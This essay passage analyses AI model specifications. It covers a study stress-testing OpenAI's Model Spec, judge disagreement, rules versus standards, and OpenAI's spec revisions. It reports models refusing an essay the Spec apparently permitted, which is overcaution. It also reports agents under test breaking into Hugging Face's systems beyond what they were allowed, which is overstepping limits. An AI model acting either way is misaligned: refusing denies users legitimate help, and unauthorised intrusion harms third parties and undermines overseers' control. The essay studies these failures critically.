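Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, which strongly opposed a value, to 6, which strongly favoured it, and placed the models' answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models scored 1 and the other six scored 4, the standard deviation would be 1.5.

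In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. These numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. Disagreement between different companies' models also doesn't show that any specification is faulty, since the companies may want different behaviour.

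The more useful test checked answers from OpenAI's five models against the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, which Zhang and colleagues called the only detailed specification then available to the public. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged the answers. An answer failed if at least two of them rated it as breaking the Spec or rated its compliance as unclear.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one model failed | All five failed |
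|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When researchers sorted scenarios by how much five OpenAI models disagreed, the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the likely explanation is that hardly any answer could have passed.

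Zhang and colleagues then read examples and found several kinds of fault, including a contradiction between assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. Some requests had a plausible use in research but carried a risk that OpenAI had not listed among its restrictions. A model could break the safety principles by answering such a request, or the principle of assuming good intentions by refusing it.

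Another fault was vague wording. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer focused on fairness and another's on the market. The judges found that neither took an objective point of view, but it isn't clear what an objective answer would be.

The Spec also had gaps. When a user who felt in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternatives. The judges passed all the answers because the Spec had no standard for distinguishing a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one.

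The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini each found fault with about 36%. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time. They would have agreed 52% of the time if they had marked answers at random at their average rate, so their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the course because it contained nothing false, but Claude failed it because it left out well-established science. People may do no better. Zhang and colleagues cited research by Buyl and others in which human annotators also had considerable discretion, even with a detailed specification.

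The study is good evidence that the April 2025 Spec contained real conflicts and ambiguities, because readers can check the examples. Its percentages are less reliable, because they depend on judges that often disagreed and because several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The study also sampled less than 3% of the about 5.5 million possible pairs of its 3,307 values, and a real request can involve more than two values. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, so some of the faults may no longer exist.

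### Faults in the document and faults in the model

When a model behaves badly, its developers have to find out whether the specification is wrong or the model has not followed it. DEC's engineers didn't have to do this with R1, because they could rely on the interpreter to carry out the rules as written.

To check whether a specification is clear, developers can give it to several careful readers along with a request. If the readers agree on the right answer and the model gives a different one, the fault is in the model or its training. If they can't agree, the developers need to rewrite the specification, because more training on an ambiguous sentence would only teach the model whichever reading its graders prefer.

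This test can be hard to apply. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a sign of tension in the Spec between factual accuracy and presenting every point of view. But they also noted that OpenAI had declared no topic off limits and, in its tobacco example, had told models to help without moralising. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Spec permitted the essay and that the models had learned to be too cautious.

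OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec, and gave four reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the text, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. To find such problems, OpenAI released a set of tests in March 2026 that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. Its newer models did better than its older ones, though OpenAI noted that a small part of the difference came from judging old models by new policies.

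In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's Spec already prohibited this. Since September 2025, it had limited agents to actions that the user had explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and agents were supposed to minimise irreversible effects. A test of an agent's abilities clearly did not imply permission to attack another company. CNA described the case as an example of how advanced models can break rules while pursuing the goals they have been given.

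One possible excuse is that an agent in a test may treat everything around it as simulated. OpenAI closed this gap in the text in the October version by telling the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. But the earlier limit on agents' actions had not stopped the attack, and the clearer wording will work only if training makes the model follow it.

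### When detailed rules are worth writing

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it required. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the details in advance, but standards usually cost more to apply, because each driver and each court has to work them out again. It is therefore worth writing the details in advance when similar cases recur often.

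Suppose a rule takes R hours to write and r hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes S hours to write and s hours to apply. Over n cases, the rule takes less total time if R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r). If the rule takes 100 hours to write and six minutes to apply, and the standard takes ten hours to write and an hour to apply, the rule takes less total time after 100 cases.

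A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users receives many kinds of request far more often than that, which favours detailed guidance for common requests. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act as lawmakers intend when they can easily find out what the law requires, which is another reason for detailed guidance. A company that builds an application on a model similarly benefits if it can predict what the model will do.

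The comparison with law is imperfect, because a model can apply a standard in seconds. The main drawback of leaving a decision to a model's judgement is that it may judge badly or inconsistently. This is why both developers have absolute rules about some very rare requests. Few people ask for help with a bioweapon, so Kaplow's argument from frequency gives little reason to write a rule about it, but a single mistake could be catastrophic. An absolute rule is also harder to argue away. If a user invents a story in which the information would save lives, a model that follows an absolute prohibition can refuse without having to decide whether the story is true.

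Judgement is more useful when cases are unfamiliar or when legitimate aims conflict in ways nobody could list. More detailed rules can cover some of these cases, and Kaplow separated how detailed a law should be from when someone settles its content. But each new exception can combine with earlier ones, as it did in the disk-placement rules, and the model still has to judge whether an exception applies.

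When a specification leaves more to judgement, the model's behaviour depends more on the values it picked up in training. Where answers in the stress test diverged, those from Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while those from OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. A user who receives one of these answers may not know that it reflects a choice between values. If the developer had written a rule, the user could at least read it and object.

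Research on how to word the principles has not settled how specific they should be. A study by Kyrychenko and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that a principle's effect in training depended on how abstract and how specific it was, and on whether it was phrased positively or negatively. The patterns were opposite for models with only basic training and models trained further, so a developer can't assume that wording that worked well for one model will work for another.
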